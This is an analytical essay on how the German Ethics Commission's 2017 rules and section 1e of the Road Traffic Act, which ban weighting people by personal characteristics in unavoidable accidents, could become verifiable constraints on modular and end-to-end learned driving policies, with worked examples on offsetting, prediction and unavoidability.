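# Turning ethics commission rulings into verifiable constraints on learned driving policies

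## Driving software and the commission's rules

In automated driving, software controls a road vehicle for part or all of a journey. Engineers grade these systems by level. At Level 2 the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. At Level 4 it does all the driving on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain conditions, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. No system avoids every collision, so the software will sometimes be in control when someone is about to get hurt. In 2017 a German government commission ruled that in such moments automated cars must not distinguish between people by age, gender or constitution. Germany wrote the ban into law in 2021.

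Much of today's driving software consists of neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples of driving. The ban is worded like an instruction to a programmer, but no programmer writes out a network's behaviour line by line. How anyone could check such a network against the ban depends on how the software is structured.

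### From sensors to steering

The driving stack is all the software that drives a vehicle, from sensing to control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes its classical form as a chain of four modules. The perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects with their type, position and speed. If a woman is standing at the kerb beside a parked van, the list contains a stationary pedestrian and a stationary van. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, and might estimate a one in ten chance that the woman steps into the road. The planning module then computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, perhaps slowing the car and shifting it half a metre away from her. The control module converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

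The driving policy is the function that turns what the vehicle senses into a path or into steering and braking commands. A policy is learned if it, or some part of it, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

Modular stacks contain learned parts too. In 2017 the commission already gave object identification as an example of software that engineers train. Engineers build the modules separately and can read what passes between them, so they can trace a fault to one module and replace it without changing the rest. The drawback is that the modules may not work well together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module may score well on a measure of detection that has little to do with good planning. A prediction module may also produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous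 Driving Training* (2026) lists the spread of errors from one module to the next among the main weaknesses of modular stacks. If perception misses the woman at the kerb, the planner will not take her into account.

End-to-end systems are the answer to this problem. Tesla's is the best-known one on the road, though the driver remains fully responsible. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, described a single network that takes in raw video and produces the car's next action. The network no longer has to list vehicles and road edges along the way. Elluswamy put thirty seconds of input at about two billion tokens (small units of data) and the output at about two, one for steering and one for acceleration. Eleven European countries had permitted the system by mid-November 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *Tesla FSD nun in 11 europäischen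 Ländern zugelassen*. Germany was not one of them, though its transport ministry had backed EU-wide approval in October, as Nedelea reported in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has built something in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that feed a third. The first quickly fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects. The second is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, which handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The third, the decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. During training, error signals pass backwards through all three networks, so Waymo trains the system end to end even though it has separate parts. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving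 systems are more similar than people think* cites an interview in which Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov made the point that "end-to-end" describes a way of training rather than an architecture.

Waymo's design stands out because it keeps readable objects in the middle of the stack and uses a separate onboard layer to check every trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it chose this design because people can hardly tell how a pure end-to-end system arrives at its output. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, as Tesla has in the opposite one, and Understanding AI suspects that the real differences are smaller than either company admits.

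NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes CLA runs an end-to-end network for the core driving in parallel with a classical safety stack. On 20 November 2026, Mercedes announced that the German vehicle authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), had approved its MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO for assisted driving along a whole navigation route, including city traffic. It is a Level 2 system, and its launch in Germany is planned for the first half of 2027 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*).

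### Where a distinction between people could arise

In a modular stack with a hand-written planner, the obvious place is the cost function. Such a planner generates many candidate trajectories, gives each a score, and picks the one with the lowest. A simple score for a trajectory τ might be

J(τ) = w₁ · delay + w₂ · discomfort + w₃ · Σᵢ pᵢ(τ) · hᵢ(τ)

where pᵢ is the probability of hitting person i, hᵢ is how badly the impact would injure that person, and the w's are weights that an engineer chose. To make the car favour the young over the old, a programmer would multiply each person's term by a factor that depends on age. An inspector with access to the source code could find that factor. Something subtler is also possible: if the injury estimate hᵢ takes age as an input, age affects the choice of path although nobody ranked anyone.

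Age can also affect the planner through prediction, which is less obvious. A child beside a ball is more likely to run into the road than an adult waiting with a suitcase, and a good prediction module will forecast this. The planner then gives the child more room, even though it has no term for age. Most people would want this in ordinary traffic, but the planner still uses the same forecasts in the last second before a collision, when the commission's ban applies.

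An end-to-end network may have no term or forecast to inspect. The camera image shows much of what a bystander could see of a person, including signs of age and often of gender, but there is no separate "age" input for engineers to delete. Any difference in treatment would be spread across a very large number of weights and could arise without anyone intending it. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post by Elluswamy saying that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that they absorb people's values from the human driving in their training data. If so, they could also pick up habits that drivers would not defend, such as braking later for some pedestrians than for others. Finding out whether a given network has done so requires measurement.

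Waymo's readable objects help only partly, because the decoder also receives embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that get their meaning from training. Understanding AI suggests that for a pedestrian, these numbers might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. An engineer can confirm that the perception network found the pedestrian, but this doesn't show what else about the pedestrian reached the decoder.

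Developers have ways to inspect these networks. Besides control actions, Tesla's network can output a three-dimensional map of the scene or explain in words why it took an action. Elluswamy calls these other outputs auxiliary, so an explanation is weak evidence of why the car steered as it did. Motional, another developer of automated vehicles, has worked with researchers at MIT on a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network, which translates the internal state of a driving network into concepts that people understand.

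### The Ethics Commission

The German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016, and it first met on 30 September of that year. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), describes its task as developing "the necessary ethical guidelines" for such driving. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the fourteen-member commission. Its members included lawyers, philosophers and engineers, as well as a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the ADAC motoring club, the head of the national consumer federation and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The commission divided its work among five groups, and the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led the one on unavoidable harm. The commission heard outside experts in January 2017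 and took test drives in experimental cars.

Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the commission's report in Berlin on 20 June 2017 (acatech, *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines*, 2017). It contained twenty rules, which had no legal force of their own. Germany's federal government responded that August by sending parliament an action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017).

The rules cover far more than accidents. The opening ones set the purpose of the technology and the condition for licensing it, which is that it should do less harm than human drivers do. Others deal with liability, hacking, personal data, the handover between car and driver, and driving lessons. Five bear directly on how the software drives:

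- Rule 5: designers must use every technical means to keep critical situations from arising, including dilemma situations, in which every option open to the vehicle harms or endangers someone.
- Rule 7: where harm is unavoidable, the system must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8: nobody can standardise or program genuine dilemmas, such as one life against another, in a way that is beyond ethical question.
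- Rule 9: in unavoidable accidents, the commission strictly forbids any "distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".
- Rule 18: systems that keep learning while in operation must meet the safety requirements for vehicle control and must not undermine the other rules.

The Ethics Commission distinguished learning systems, which engineers train during development, from self-learning systems, which keep improving themselves on the road, so that two cars of the same model would gradually come to behave differently. Rule 18 restricts only the self-learning kind, which the commission wanted kept out of safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty about its behaviour. Waymo says it retrains its software centrally and deploys the new version only after tests and a safety review. By the commission's definitions, Waymo's software is a learning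 system, so this restriction does not apply to it, but the ban on personal distinctions does.

The commission was writing about Levels 4 and 5 and admitted that it was ahead of the technology. No car in 2017 could reliably estimate the consequences of different crashes and weigh them against each other. The commission's wording also suits an earlier kind of software. Rule 7 says what systems "must be programmed" to do, and Rule 9 permits, under conditions, "general programming" that lowers the number of injuries. A network like Tesla's has no program text where an engineer could implement such a requirement, so the requirement has to be restated in terms of what the car does.

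### Constraints and costs

Driving software can treat a rule as a penalty or as a constraint. A penalty worsens the score of an action that breaks the rule, but a large enough advantage elsewhere can outweigh it. A constraint rules out every action that breaks the rule, whatever its advantages.

Elluswamy gives an everyday example in which a large puddle covers the car's lane and the way round it leads through the oncoming lane. Suppose a planner chooses the option with the lower penalty. Driving through the puddle has a penalty of 5 points, and using the oncoming lane has a penalty of 2 points plus 1,000 times the probability of a collision. On an empty road with a clear view, that probability might be 0.0001, so the detour's penalty is 2.1 points and the car goes round. If a vehicle is approaching and the probability rises to 0.01, the detour's penalty is 12 points and the car drives through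 the puddle. But if the puddle were a deep pothole with a penalty of 20 points, the car would take the detour to avoid damaging its suspension, despite a 1% chance of a head-on collision with the approaching vehicle.

An engineer could raise the penalty for collisions, but an obstacle with a large enough penalty of its own would always outweigh it. With a constraint, the planner minimises J(τ) only over trajectories whose collision probability stays below, say, 0.001. It discards the detour before comparing any scores, however deep the pothole is. Constraints also need to be chosen carefully, since an absolute ban on crossing the centre line would leave the car stuck behind every broken-down van. Elluswamy uses the puddle to argue that such trade-offs are too hard to write down and that a network should learn them from human driving. The argument is persuasive for puddles but much less so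 for prohibitions, because nobody has to decide how to weigh a prohibited action against other goals.

The commission's rules include both quantities to minimize and constraints. Rule 5 calls for "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users, which engineers can treat as a quantity to minimize. Rule 7 sets a ranking by giving human life unconditional priority when harm is unavoidable. No amount of property damage outweighs an injury, and property counts only when choosing between options that are equally safe for people. The first sentence of Rule 9 is a constraint, with no stated benefit that could justify an exception.

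Training a network does not by itself produce constraints. Waymo trains its policy partly in simulation with rewards and penalties, but a trained network may still output a penalised action in a scene where other rewards outweigh the penalty, or in one unlike anything in its training. One use of a separate checking layer is to catch such actions. Waymo's layer, which it calls a "hard backstop", tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, though the company also describes the layer as AI-based. Even a perfect layer of this type would not enforce Rule 9. A single trajectory can show that the car is about to run a red light, but detecting discrimination in a swerve requires knowing what the car would have done had the person in front of it been forty years older.

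### From a rule to a certificate

Getting from a rule in the commission's report to an approved car requires four separate tasks: interpreting the rule, specifying it, producing evidence that a system meets it, and certifying that evidence. Rule 7 shows how they differ.

The Ethics Commission's general rule ranks property damage below injury to people, but the commission itself raised the case of a car that hits a road tanker and causes an oil spill, or brings down the power grid of a large city. Such damage can lead to injuries. The commission kept the rule because it considered the rule technically feasible and expected it to prevent the most harm in most cases. Before engineers implement the rule, lawyers and ethicists still have to decide whether a car must take these indirect injuries into account.

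Specification turns the interpreted rule into a statement about inputs and outputs that is either true or false of a given system. For example, the specification could require the policy to output a trajectory with an estimated probability of injury below 1 in 10,000 whenever one is available, regardless of damage to property. The rule contains no threshold and leaves open whose estimate counts and how far ahead to predict. Whoever writes the specification makes those choices, and two engineers who agree on what Rule 7 means could make them differently.

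Evidence of whether the system meets the specification may come from formal verification or scenario-based testing. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined set. Scenario-based testing runs the vehicle through a structured set of traffic situations in simulation, on a track or on the road. In a modular stack, engineers can also examine each part separately and read the planner's cost function if people wrote it. They can do little of this with a single end-to-end network, so the evidence has to come from the network's behaviour or from proofs about its weights.

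Certification is a judgement by someone other than the manufacturer that the evidence is good enough. Cars are certified mainly through type approval, in which an authority decides before sale whether a vehicle type meets the legal requirements. The commission's Rule 3 calls for official licensing and monitoring, and its Rule 18 recommends that a neutral body collect relevant traffic scenarios in a central catalogue, which could then be used to develop standards and acceptance tests. An authority can only judge the evidence against the specification it has. If the specification left out knock-on injuries, even a flawless proof that a car meets the 1-in-10,000 condition would not cover the burning tanker case.

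## What the ban on personal distinctions forbids

Like Rule 7, Rule 9 needs interpreting before anyone can turn it into a specification. It has four sentences in the English edition of the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the transport ministry (then abbreviated BMVI). One sentence bans distinctions by personal features. Another bans offsetting, or trading one person's life or injury against another's, for example by sacrificing one person to save several. A third leaves room for programming that reduces injuries overall, and the fourth protects people who had no part in creating the danger. German law has adopted only some of these provisions, and in different words.

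### The text of Rule 9

The ban in the opening sentence, the personal-features rule, uses the broad phrase "any distinction". Software that merely registers a pedestrian as a child has already distinguished her from an adult. The German original is narrower. It uses the noun *Qualifizierung*, which suggests grading people or sorting them into classes. The lawyer Stefan Hessel (2021) reproduced the term in his written advice to parliament, *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*. Under the German wording, a car may arguably recognise a child as long as it does not rank her above or below anyone else.

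The traits the rule lists (age, gender and constitution) make more sense as examples than as a complete list. If the list were complete, a car could choose between people by skin colour or religion, which nobody on the commission can have wanted. The ban also applies whoever benefits, so a car breaks the rule if it spares a child because she is young or an adult because he supports a family.

The commission took the ban on offsetting so seriously that it classed any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong. But if engineers made "never kill" a constraint, the software might have no permitted action in a dilemma. The rule against using personal features is much easier to treat as a constraint, because a car can always choose without using anyone's age or gender, for example by braking in its lane.

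The commission calls every death a wrong, but it does not hold the manufacturer liable for every death. It compared the software to an airbag that inflates wrongly and kills someone. The manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise such risks.

The ethics commission wrote only that general programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". In its action plan of August 2017, the German federal government took this to mean programming that stays within the bans. On that reading, reducing the total number of injuries cannot justify distinguishing between people by age.

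The last sentence of Rule 9 forbids those who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who do not. A car may not save its one passenger by swerving into a family in their front garden. The software therefore has to distinguish between people by their role in the situation, though not by personal features. The commission did not define who counts as uninvolved. The family clearly does, and the commission treated the driver or user of a car as involved. Pedestrians crossing the street are harder to classify. The sentence protects very few people if using the road makes someone involved, but most of the people a car is likely to hit if it doesn't.

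### The argument from human dignity

The commission's case against offsetting has four steps:

1. Some acts are incompatible with human dignity, which Article 1(1) of the German constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. The state must not commit them whatever the consequences. The commission's example is torture in state custody.
2. Sacrificing innocent people to save others is such an act, because it reduces them to an instrument.
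3. A car that steers at one person in order to save several sacrifices that person.
4. Software must therefore not offset lives.

The second step rests on the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 February 2006. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 had allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use as a weapon against people, if nothing else could stop it. The court struck down this power, holding that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects of an operation to save others. It also held that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board would not violate human dignity.

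The court also rejected two arguments that come up again with cars. The first was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects human life equally, however long a person has left. The second was that anyone who boards a plane implicitly agrees to be shot down in such an emergency. The court called this an unrealistic fiction.

The commission acknowledged that the court's position is controversial among constitutional lawyers and ethicists, but said that lawmakers should observe it anyway. A German legislature has good reason to do so, since it has to comply with the constitution. That reason carries less weight with someone who asks whether the court was right. A critic can say that the people on the ground have dignity too, and that refusing to shoot leaves more of them dead.

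The usual reply, that the state would be killing the passengers whereas the hijackers would be killing the people on the ground, doesn't transfer well to driving. If a car stays in its lane and runs over three people, the car has killed them, and there is no hijacker to blame. The difference between killing and letting die is much smaller when the same car would kill either group. Many people give some weight to the remaining difference, between continuing on a path and redirecting the danger towards someone who was safe, but it is a weaker basis for an absolute ban.

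The third step is also open to an objection, though it has more force in moral philosophy than in German constitutional law. A car that swerves away from three people and hits a fourth has not used her as a means, because the three would have survived even if she had not been there. The same was true of the passengers in the aircraft, but the court still found that the state would be treating them as objects, because it would be disposing of their lives for the benefit of others.

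The commission was also cautious because automation changes who makes the decision. It described a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff, but in an automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would have made that choice for the occupant in advance. The commission thought that people would then no longer be autonomous in matters of their own life and death, and it refused to impose any duty to sacrifice oneself for others. This is a good argument against programming a car to kill its occupant, but it has little bearing on a choice between two pedestrians, because neither of them would have made the decision under a human driver either.

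None of this explains why distinctions based on personal features in particular are forbidden. The BMVI report's section on this subject has "no selection of humans" in its heading, next to the ban on offsetting, but its argument covers only offsetting. Forbidding personal distinctions requires the separate premise that nobody's life counts for more than anyone else's. The 2006 judgment comes close to supplying that premise for age, because if people with minutes left to live have full protection, so does a man of eighty.

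Someone who accepts equal worth might still want to favour the person with more years left to live. An eight-year-old stands to lose perhaps seventy-five years and an eighty-year-old perhaps nine, so saving the child preserves more of what both of them value. A defender of the rule can answer that a driver who swerves towards an older man makes one decision in one emergency, whereas a ranking in the software of a whole fleet would apply to every older person on every street, and they would know it. This seems to me the better argument for the rule, and it also explains why the ban matters even if the software seldom has to make such a choice.

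Rule 8 also draws on German criminal law, which separates wrongness from guilt. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable in the circumstances. The commission argued that nobody can turn these after-the-fact verdicts on particular cases into general instructions for software. Hessel goes further and argues that the criminal law's provisions for emergencies cannot cover automated cars at all, because the cars, unlike a panicking driver, can evaluate many options in a very short time.

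### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

The commission did not want to rule out every attempt to reduce casualties. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will later be standing in front of the car, so a program that prefers property damage to injury, injury to death, and fewer victims to more might be in everyone's interest, including those it eventually harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which seriously harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand but lowers everyone's overall risk. It thought such programming could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

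That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose there are 100 collisions a year in which a car must hit either one person walking alone or a group of three, and everyone it hits dies. If the car chooses at random, it kills 200 people on average (50 who were alone and 150 in groups). If it always hits the smaller number, it kills 100. For someone equally likely to be any of the four people, the chance of dying in such a collision falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

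Some people are more likely than others to be the one walking alone. Let q be the probability that a particular person involved in such a collision is in that position. This person's chance of dying is 1/2 under the random rule and q under the rule that minimises deaths, so the second rule is better for them only if q is below 1/2. A nurse who always walks home alone after a night shift has a q close to 1, so her risk in these collisions nearly doubles. If older people walk alone more often than schoolchildren do, minimising deaths also moves risk from the young to the old, even though the software has no information about age.

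The answer also depends on what the automated cars are compared with. Suppose that human drivers would have caused 300 such collisions and hit either side at random. They would have killed 150 people walking alone, while the automated cars kill 100. Even the nurse is then better off with the automated cars, though she gains much less than people who walk in groups. The program would pass if the condition were only that everybody gains, but the commission's wording suggests that everybody must gain equally, and the program fails that condition.

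The comparison with vaccination has a weakness, because a car's sensors detect everyone in front of it before it steers, whereas a vaccine does not locate the people it will harm. The commission answered that the engineers did not know these people when they wrote the program. But the members of parliament who passed the Aviation Security Act did not know the passengers either. The court still struck down their general rule, although they too had adopted it in advance and it might well have lowered the average citizen's risk of dying in an attack.

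Timing alone therefore cannot separate permissible programming from offsetting. A better distinction is between reducing a danger and moving it. Braking earlier or hitting a group at a lower speed reduces the expected number of deaths without making anyone worse off, whereas swerving from three people towards one makes that person much worse off. The commission's argument works well for braking and badly for swerving. Hessel noticed the same tension, calling it questionable that the commission allowed software to aim for the lowest number of victims while forbidding anyone to weigh one life against another.

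The commission did not settle cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save. For example, a car might slide on ice towards four people at a bus stop, with just enough grip to steer towards three of them or towards the fourth. The commission found it reasonable to demand the option that kills the fewest people. But it had not brought its discussions "to a satisfactory end", did not agree on every point, and recommended further studies. The 2006 judgment makes agreement difficult, because the passengers in the hijacked plane were also already in mortal danger, and the court did not accept this as a reason to kill them.

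### From Rule 9 to the Road Traffic Act

The German government's 2017 action plan, published within about two months of the commission's report, promised a binding legal framework for programming the computers that drive cars. The plan's summary of the commission's findings repeated the bans on offsetting and on sacrificing uninvolved people, but its list of what the law would prescribe omitted both. The list had three items: avoid dilemma situations as far as possible, put preventing injury before preventing property damage, and never grade people by personal characteristics.

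The law took nearly four more years. Steven Kleemann and Clemens Arzt, writing in the German law journal RAW in 2021, found that the ministry's first draft dealt inadequately with dilemma situations and that the legislature later improved it. The improved text went to parliament in March 2021 as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It added a new section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under subsection 2, number 2 of that section, an autonomous vehicle must comply with traffic law and have an accident-avoidance system that

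- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it cannot avoid harming one or another, with human life as the highest priority; and
- (c) provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The transport committee's amendments, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), changed many details of the bill but not these three lettered provisions. The law came into force on 28 July 2021.

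| | Rule 9 | Section 1e(2) no. 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Unavoidable accidents | Unavoidable danger to one human life or another |
| Banned treatment | Any distinction (*Qualifizierung*) | Further weighting (*Gewichtung*) |
| Traits | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | "Personal characteristics", with no list |
| Offsetting | Banned | No counterpart |
| Fewer injuries overall | "May be justifiable" | The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm |
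| Uninvolved people | Protected from sacrifice | No counterpart |

The change of wording matters most for software that recognises traits without ranking people by them. A system that identifies a pedestrian as a child makes a distinction, but it gives weight to her age only if her age changes how much her life counts. Of the three terms, the statute's *Gewichtung* is the easiest to apply to a cost function like the one in the first section, because the factor that multiplies each person's term is a weight. It is harder to apply to an end-to-end network, which has no such factor.

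The statute does not list any traits. The Bundesregierung's explanatory memorandum to its bill lists the commission's traits, but only as examples, introduced by *etwa* ("such as"), so the ban can also cover skin colour or religion. But the statute is narrower than Rule 9 in that letter (c) mentions only danger to life. Rule 9 applies when a car has to choose between breaking one person's leg and breaking another's, but letter (c), read literally, does not. The gap is small in practice, since a car about to hit a pedestrian usually endangers the pedestrian's life.

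Leaving out the ban on offsetting is a bigger change. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so letter (c) does not stop a car from choosing to hit the smaller group. Letter (a) might even encourage this, since it requires the system to aim to reduce harm. The memorandum's passage on number 2 does not mention offsetting. The government may not have wanted to legislate on a point that the commission had failed to settle, but this is a guess.

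Offsetting did not become lawful as a result. The memorandum notes that any legal rule for dilemma situations must respect human dignity and the right to life, and the 2006 judgment still binds the legislature. But the prohibition is now found only in constitutional law. The technical requirements ban weighting by personal characteristics and don't mention numbers, so a manufacturer would need a constitutional lawyer to find out whether its software may take the number of people at risk into account.

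Uninvolved people appear only in number 5, which covers manoeuvres that a human supervisor suggests to the vehicle from a control centre. The vehicle must refuse any that would endanger road users or uninvolved people. This protects both groups equally, so it differs from the commission's rule that those who create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

Reactions to the final wording differed. Kleemann and Arzt wrote in RAW that the legislature had taken up the commission's requirements for dilemma situations, though they thought the subject remained difficult legally, ethically and technically. Hessel told parliament that number 2 oversimplified the problem, and wanted a clearer provision that followed the commission more closely and fitted what the technology can do. This criticism seems fair, because the law takes up Rule 7 and the first sentence of Rule 9 but leaves out the parts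 of Rule 9 that are hardest to apply.

The system must not "provide for" (*vorsieht*) a weighting. If an engineer writes an age factor into the planner, the system provides for one. It is less clear whether a network does so if it has learned to brake later for older people without anyone having planned it. "Provide for" could refer narrowly to the design, which would make an accidental pattern merely a defect, or broadly to how the finished system behaves, whatever its developers intended. The broad reading fits the purpose better, because an unintended ranking endangers the person in front of the car as much as an intended one. The narrow reading would also let manufacturers escape the rule by replacing written code with training.

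Letter (c) is still in force as worded in the 2021 bill, according to the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the official text of the Road Traffic Act as last amended on 12 May 2026. It applies only to vehicles that drive without a driver in an approved operating area, which corresponds to Level 4. Section 1a covers automated systems that still have a driver who can take over, and its technical requirements do not mention dilemma situations. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's and the one in the Mercedes CLA are also outside section 1e. Letter (c) therefore does not apply to the software that most drivers in Germany are likely to encounter first, even if that software is steering during a crash.

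The committee's amendments in the Bundestag document also allow vehicles of the armed forces, police, fire brigades and rescue services to depart from the technical requirements, but only as far as strictly necessary for their official tasks.

European law has a very similar clause. Annex II of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers EU type approval of fully automated vehicles, forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable. Like the German clause, it does not mention offsetting. The German Act now accepts this EU approval in place of the national operating permit but still requires the vehicle to meet the conditions of section 1e(2), including letter (c), so both clauses apply.

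### Predicting behaviour and valuing lives

A driving policy can use a personal trait such as age to predict what someone will do next or to decide how much that person's life counts. The ban on personal distinctions is aimed at the second use, but both can change who gets hit.

In ordinary traffic, an autonomous car must use age to predict behaviour. German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help, and Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Act requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. The same provision also forbids the car to weight people by age in a dilemma situation. Deleting all information about age from the software would satisfy this ban but break the traffic rules.

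The difficulty arises when the two situations occur together. Suppose a car can no longer stop and may hit a child if it steers left or an adult if it steers right. The software predicts a probability of 0.8 that the child will keep running into the car's path, partly because children often do, and 0.4 that the adult will step into it. If any collision would be fatal and both lives count equally, the expected number of deaths is 0.8 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so the car steers right, towards the adult.

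If the child has seen the car and is standing still, the predicted probability on the left falls to 0.3. A car that counts both lives equally now steers left, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. A car that counts the child's life double compares 0.6 with 0.4 and still steers right. It takes the path on which it is more likely to kill someone solely because of the child's age, which is weighting in the sense of the statute.

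In the first version, age also influenced the result, but only through the forecast. The English wording of Rule 9 might forbid even this, while the statute probably allows it, since both lives had the same weight. I think the statute's rule is better, because a car whose forecasts ignored how children behave would hit more people, including children.

One reason to be careful with this answer is that a prediction from someone's age generalises about a group. The boy in front of the car may be unusually sensible, but a policy that predicts he will run treats him like other boys. In the last half-second before a collision, a person's speed and direction are probably better predictors than age. A developer with a separate prediction module could therefore leave age out at that stage and lose little accuracy.

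A developer can also hide a preference inside a forecast. One who wanted to favour children could inflate the predicted probability that they will run into the road, and no weight favouring them would appear in the code. An inspector could discover this by comparing the forecasts with what children actually do. An end-to-end network may have no forecast to compare, so it may be impossible to separate prediction from valuation by examining the network's internals.

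A car that passes a wheelchair user at two metres instead of one and a half is responding to physical constitution, one of the traits the commission lists. Rule 9 does not apply, because the car is not facing an unavoidable accident, and considerate drivers would leave the same extra room. The extra room becomes a problem only when it makes someone else worse off, for instance if the car moves over so far that it endangers an oncoming cyclist.

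In a true dilemma situation, the car may still take into account that a wheelchair user cannot jump aside, because this is a prediction about movement. It may not treat her life as less valuable because of her disability, or as more valuable out of sympathy. Rule 9 is stricter here than the constitution. Article 3(3) of the Basic Law forbids putting anyone at a disadvantage because of a disability, but does not forbid favouring them. Whether the car may also take into account that some people are more easily injured is a separate question about harm estimates.

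Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. The cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a program that minimises deaths steers towards her. Her helmet is equipment she chose to wear, and it does not obviously count as a personal feature. Letter (c) therefore probably doesn't protect her, though a court could read "personal characteristics" more broadly.

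The commission's condition that programming reduce everyone's risk of injury equally does help the cyclist who wears a helmet. A program that targets cyclists with helmets violates this condition because it shifts risk onto people who took precautions. It would also give cyclists a reason not to wear helmets. The personal-features rule therefore misses some objectionable ways of choosing a victim, and the equal-reduction condition covers some of them.

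Suppose three people are standing in the car's lane and one is on the pavement. If the car swerves onto the pavement, it sacrifices someone who was safe, which Rule 9 forbids. If all four are in the lane and the car can only choose which part of the group to hit, the commission reached no agreement on what it should do. If harder braking would stop the car after it has hit one person instead of three, without endangering anyone else, the software should obviously brake harder. Letter (c) treats all three cases alike because the car doesn't use a personal characteristic in any of them. A specification based on the statute alone would therefore not distinguish between braking harder and driving onto the pavement.

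## Unavoidable accidents and the dispute over trolley problems

Rule 9 and letter (c) of the German statute apply only when harm is unavoidable, but neither defines when an accident becomes unavoidable. The definition used determines how much of a car's behaviour the ban on personal distinctions covers.

### When an accident becomes unavoidable

Fraichard and Asama defined an "inevitable collision state" as one in which a robot will eventually hit something whatever path it takes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) used the idea to explain why even a faultless automated car will sometimes crash. Whether a car is in such a state depends on its speed, its distance from the obstacle and how quickly it reacts.

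Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. It needs half a second to detect her and apply the brakes. It then loses 8 metres per second of speed every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. With speed v, reaction time r and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v · r + v² / 2a ≈ 6.9 m + 12.1 m = 19 m

The car could also swerve. The table assumes that it must move 1.5 metres sideways to miss her, and that its tyres grip as well sideways as they do in braking.

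| Time until the car would reach her | Distance | Full braking | Full swerve without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41.7 m | Stops 23 m short | Misses her |
| 1.2 seconds | 16.7 m | Hits her at 22 km/h | Misses her |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | Hits her at 33 km/h | Hits her at about 50 km/h |

The crash can be avoided three seconds before impact but not one second before. Every accident is unavoidable an instant before impact, but few are unavoidable several seconds earlier. Goodall describes one of these few, in which a car waiting at a red light is boxed in by other vehicles while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

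Whether an accident is unavoidable also depends on which manoeuvres count. At 1.2 seconds, braking fails but a swerve works, so the accident is avoidable if the next lane is empty. If a cyclist is riding there, the swerve only changes who gets hit, and the car is in a dilemma situation. Some cars' software may be able to brake in an emergency but not swerve. An authority should not judge such a car only by the manoeuvres it can perform, because a manufacturer could then make more accidents "unavoidable" by leaving out evasive steering.

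Finally, whether an accident is unavoidable depends on the information available to the car. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 13.9 metres ahead. Anyone who had known she was coming would have braked earlier, but no sensor could have detected her behind the van. At 30 km/h, the car could have stopped in 8.5 metres. Whether this accident was unavoidable therefore depends on whether a careful driver would have passed the van at 50 km/h.

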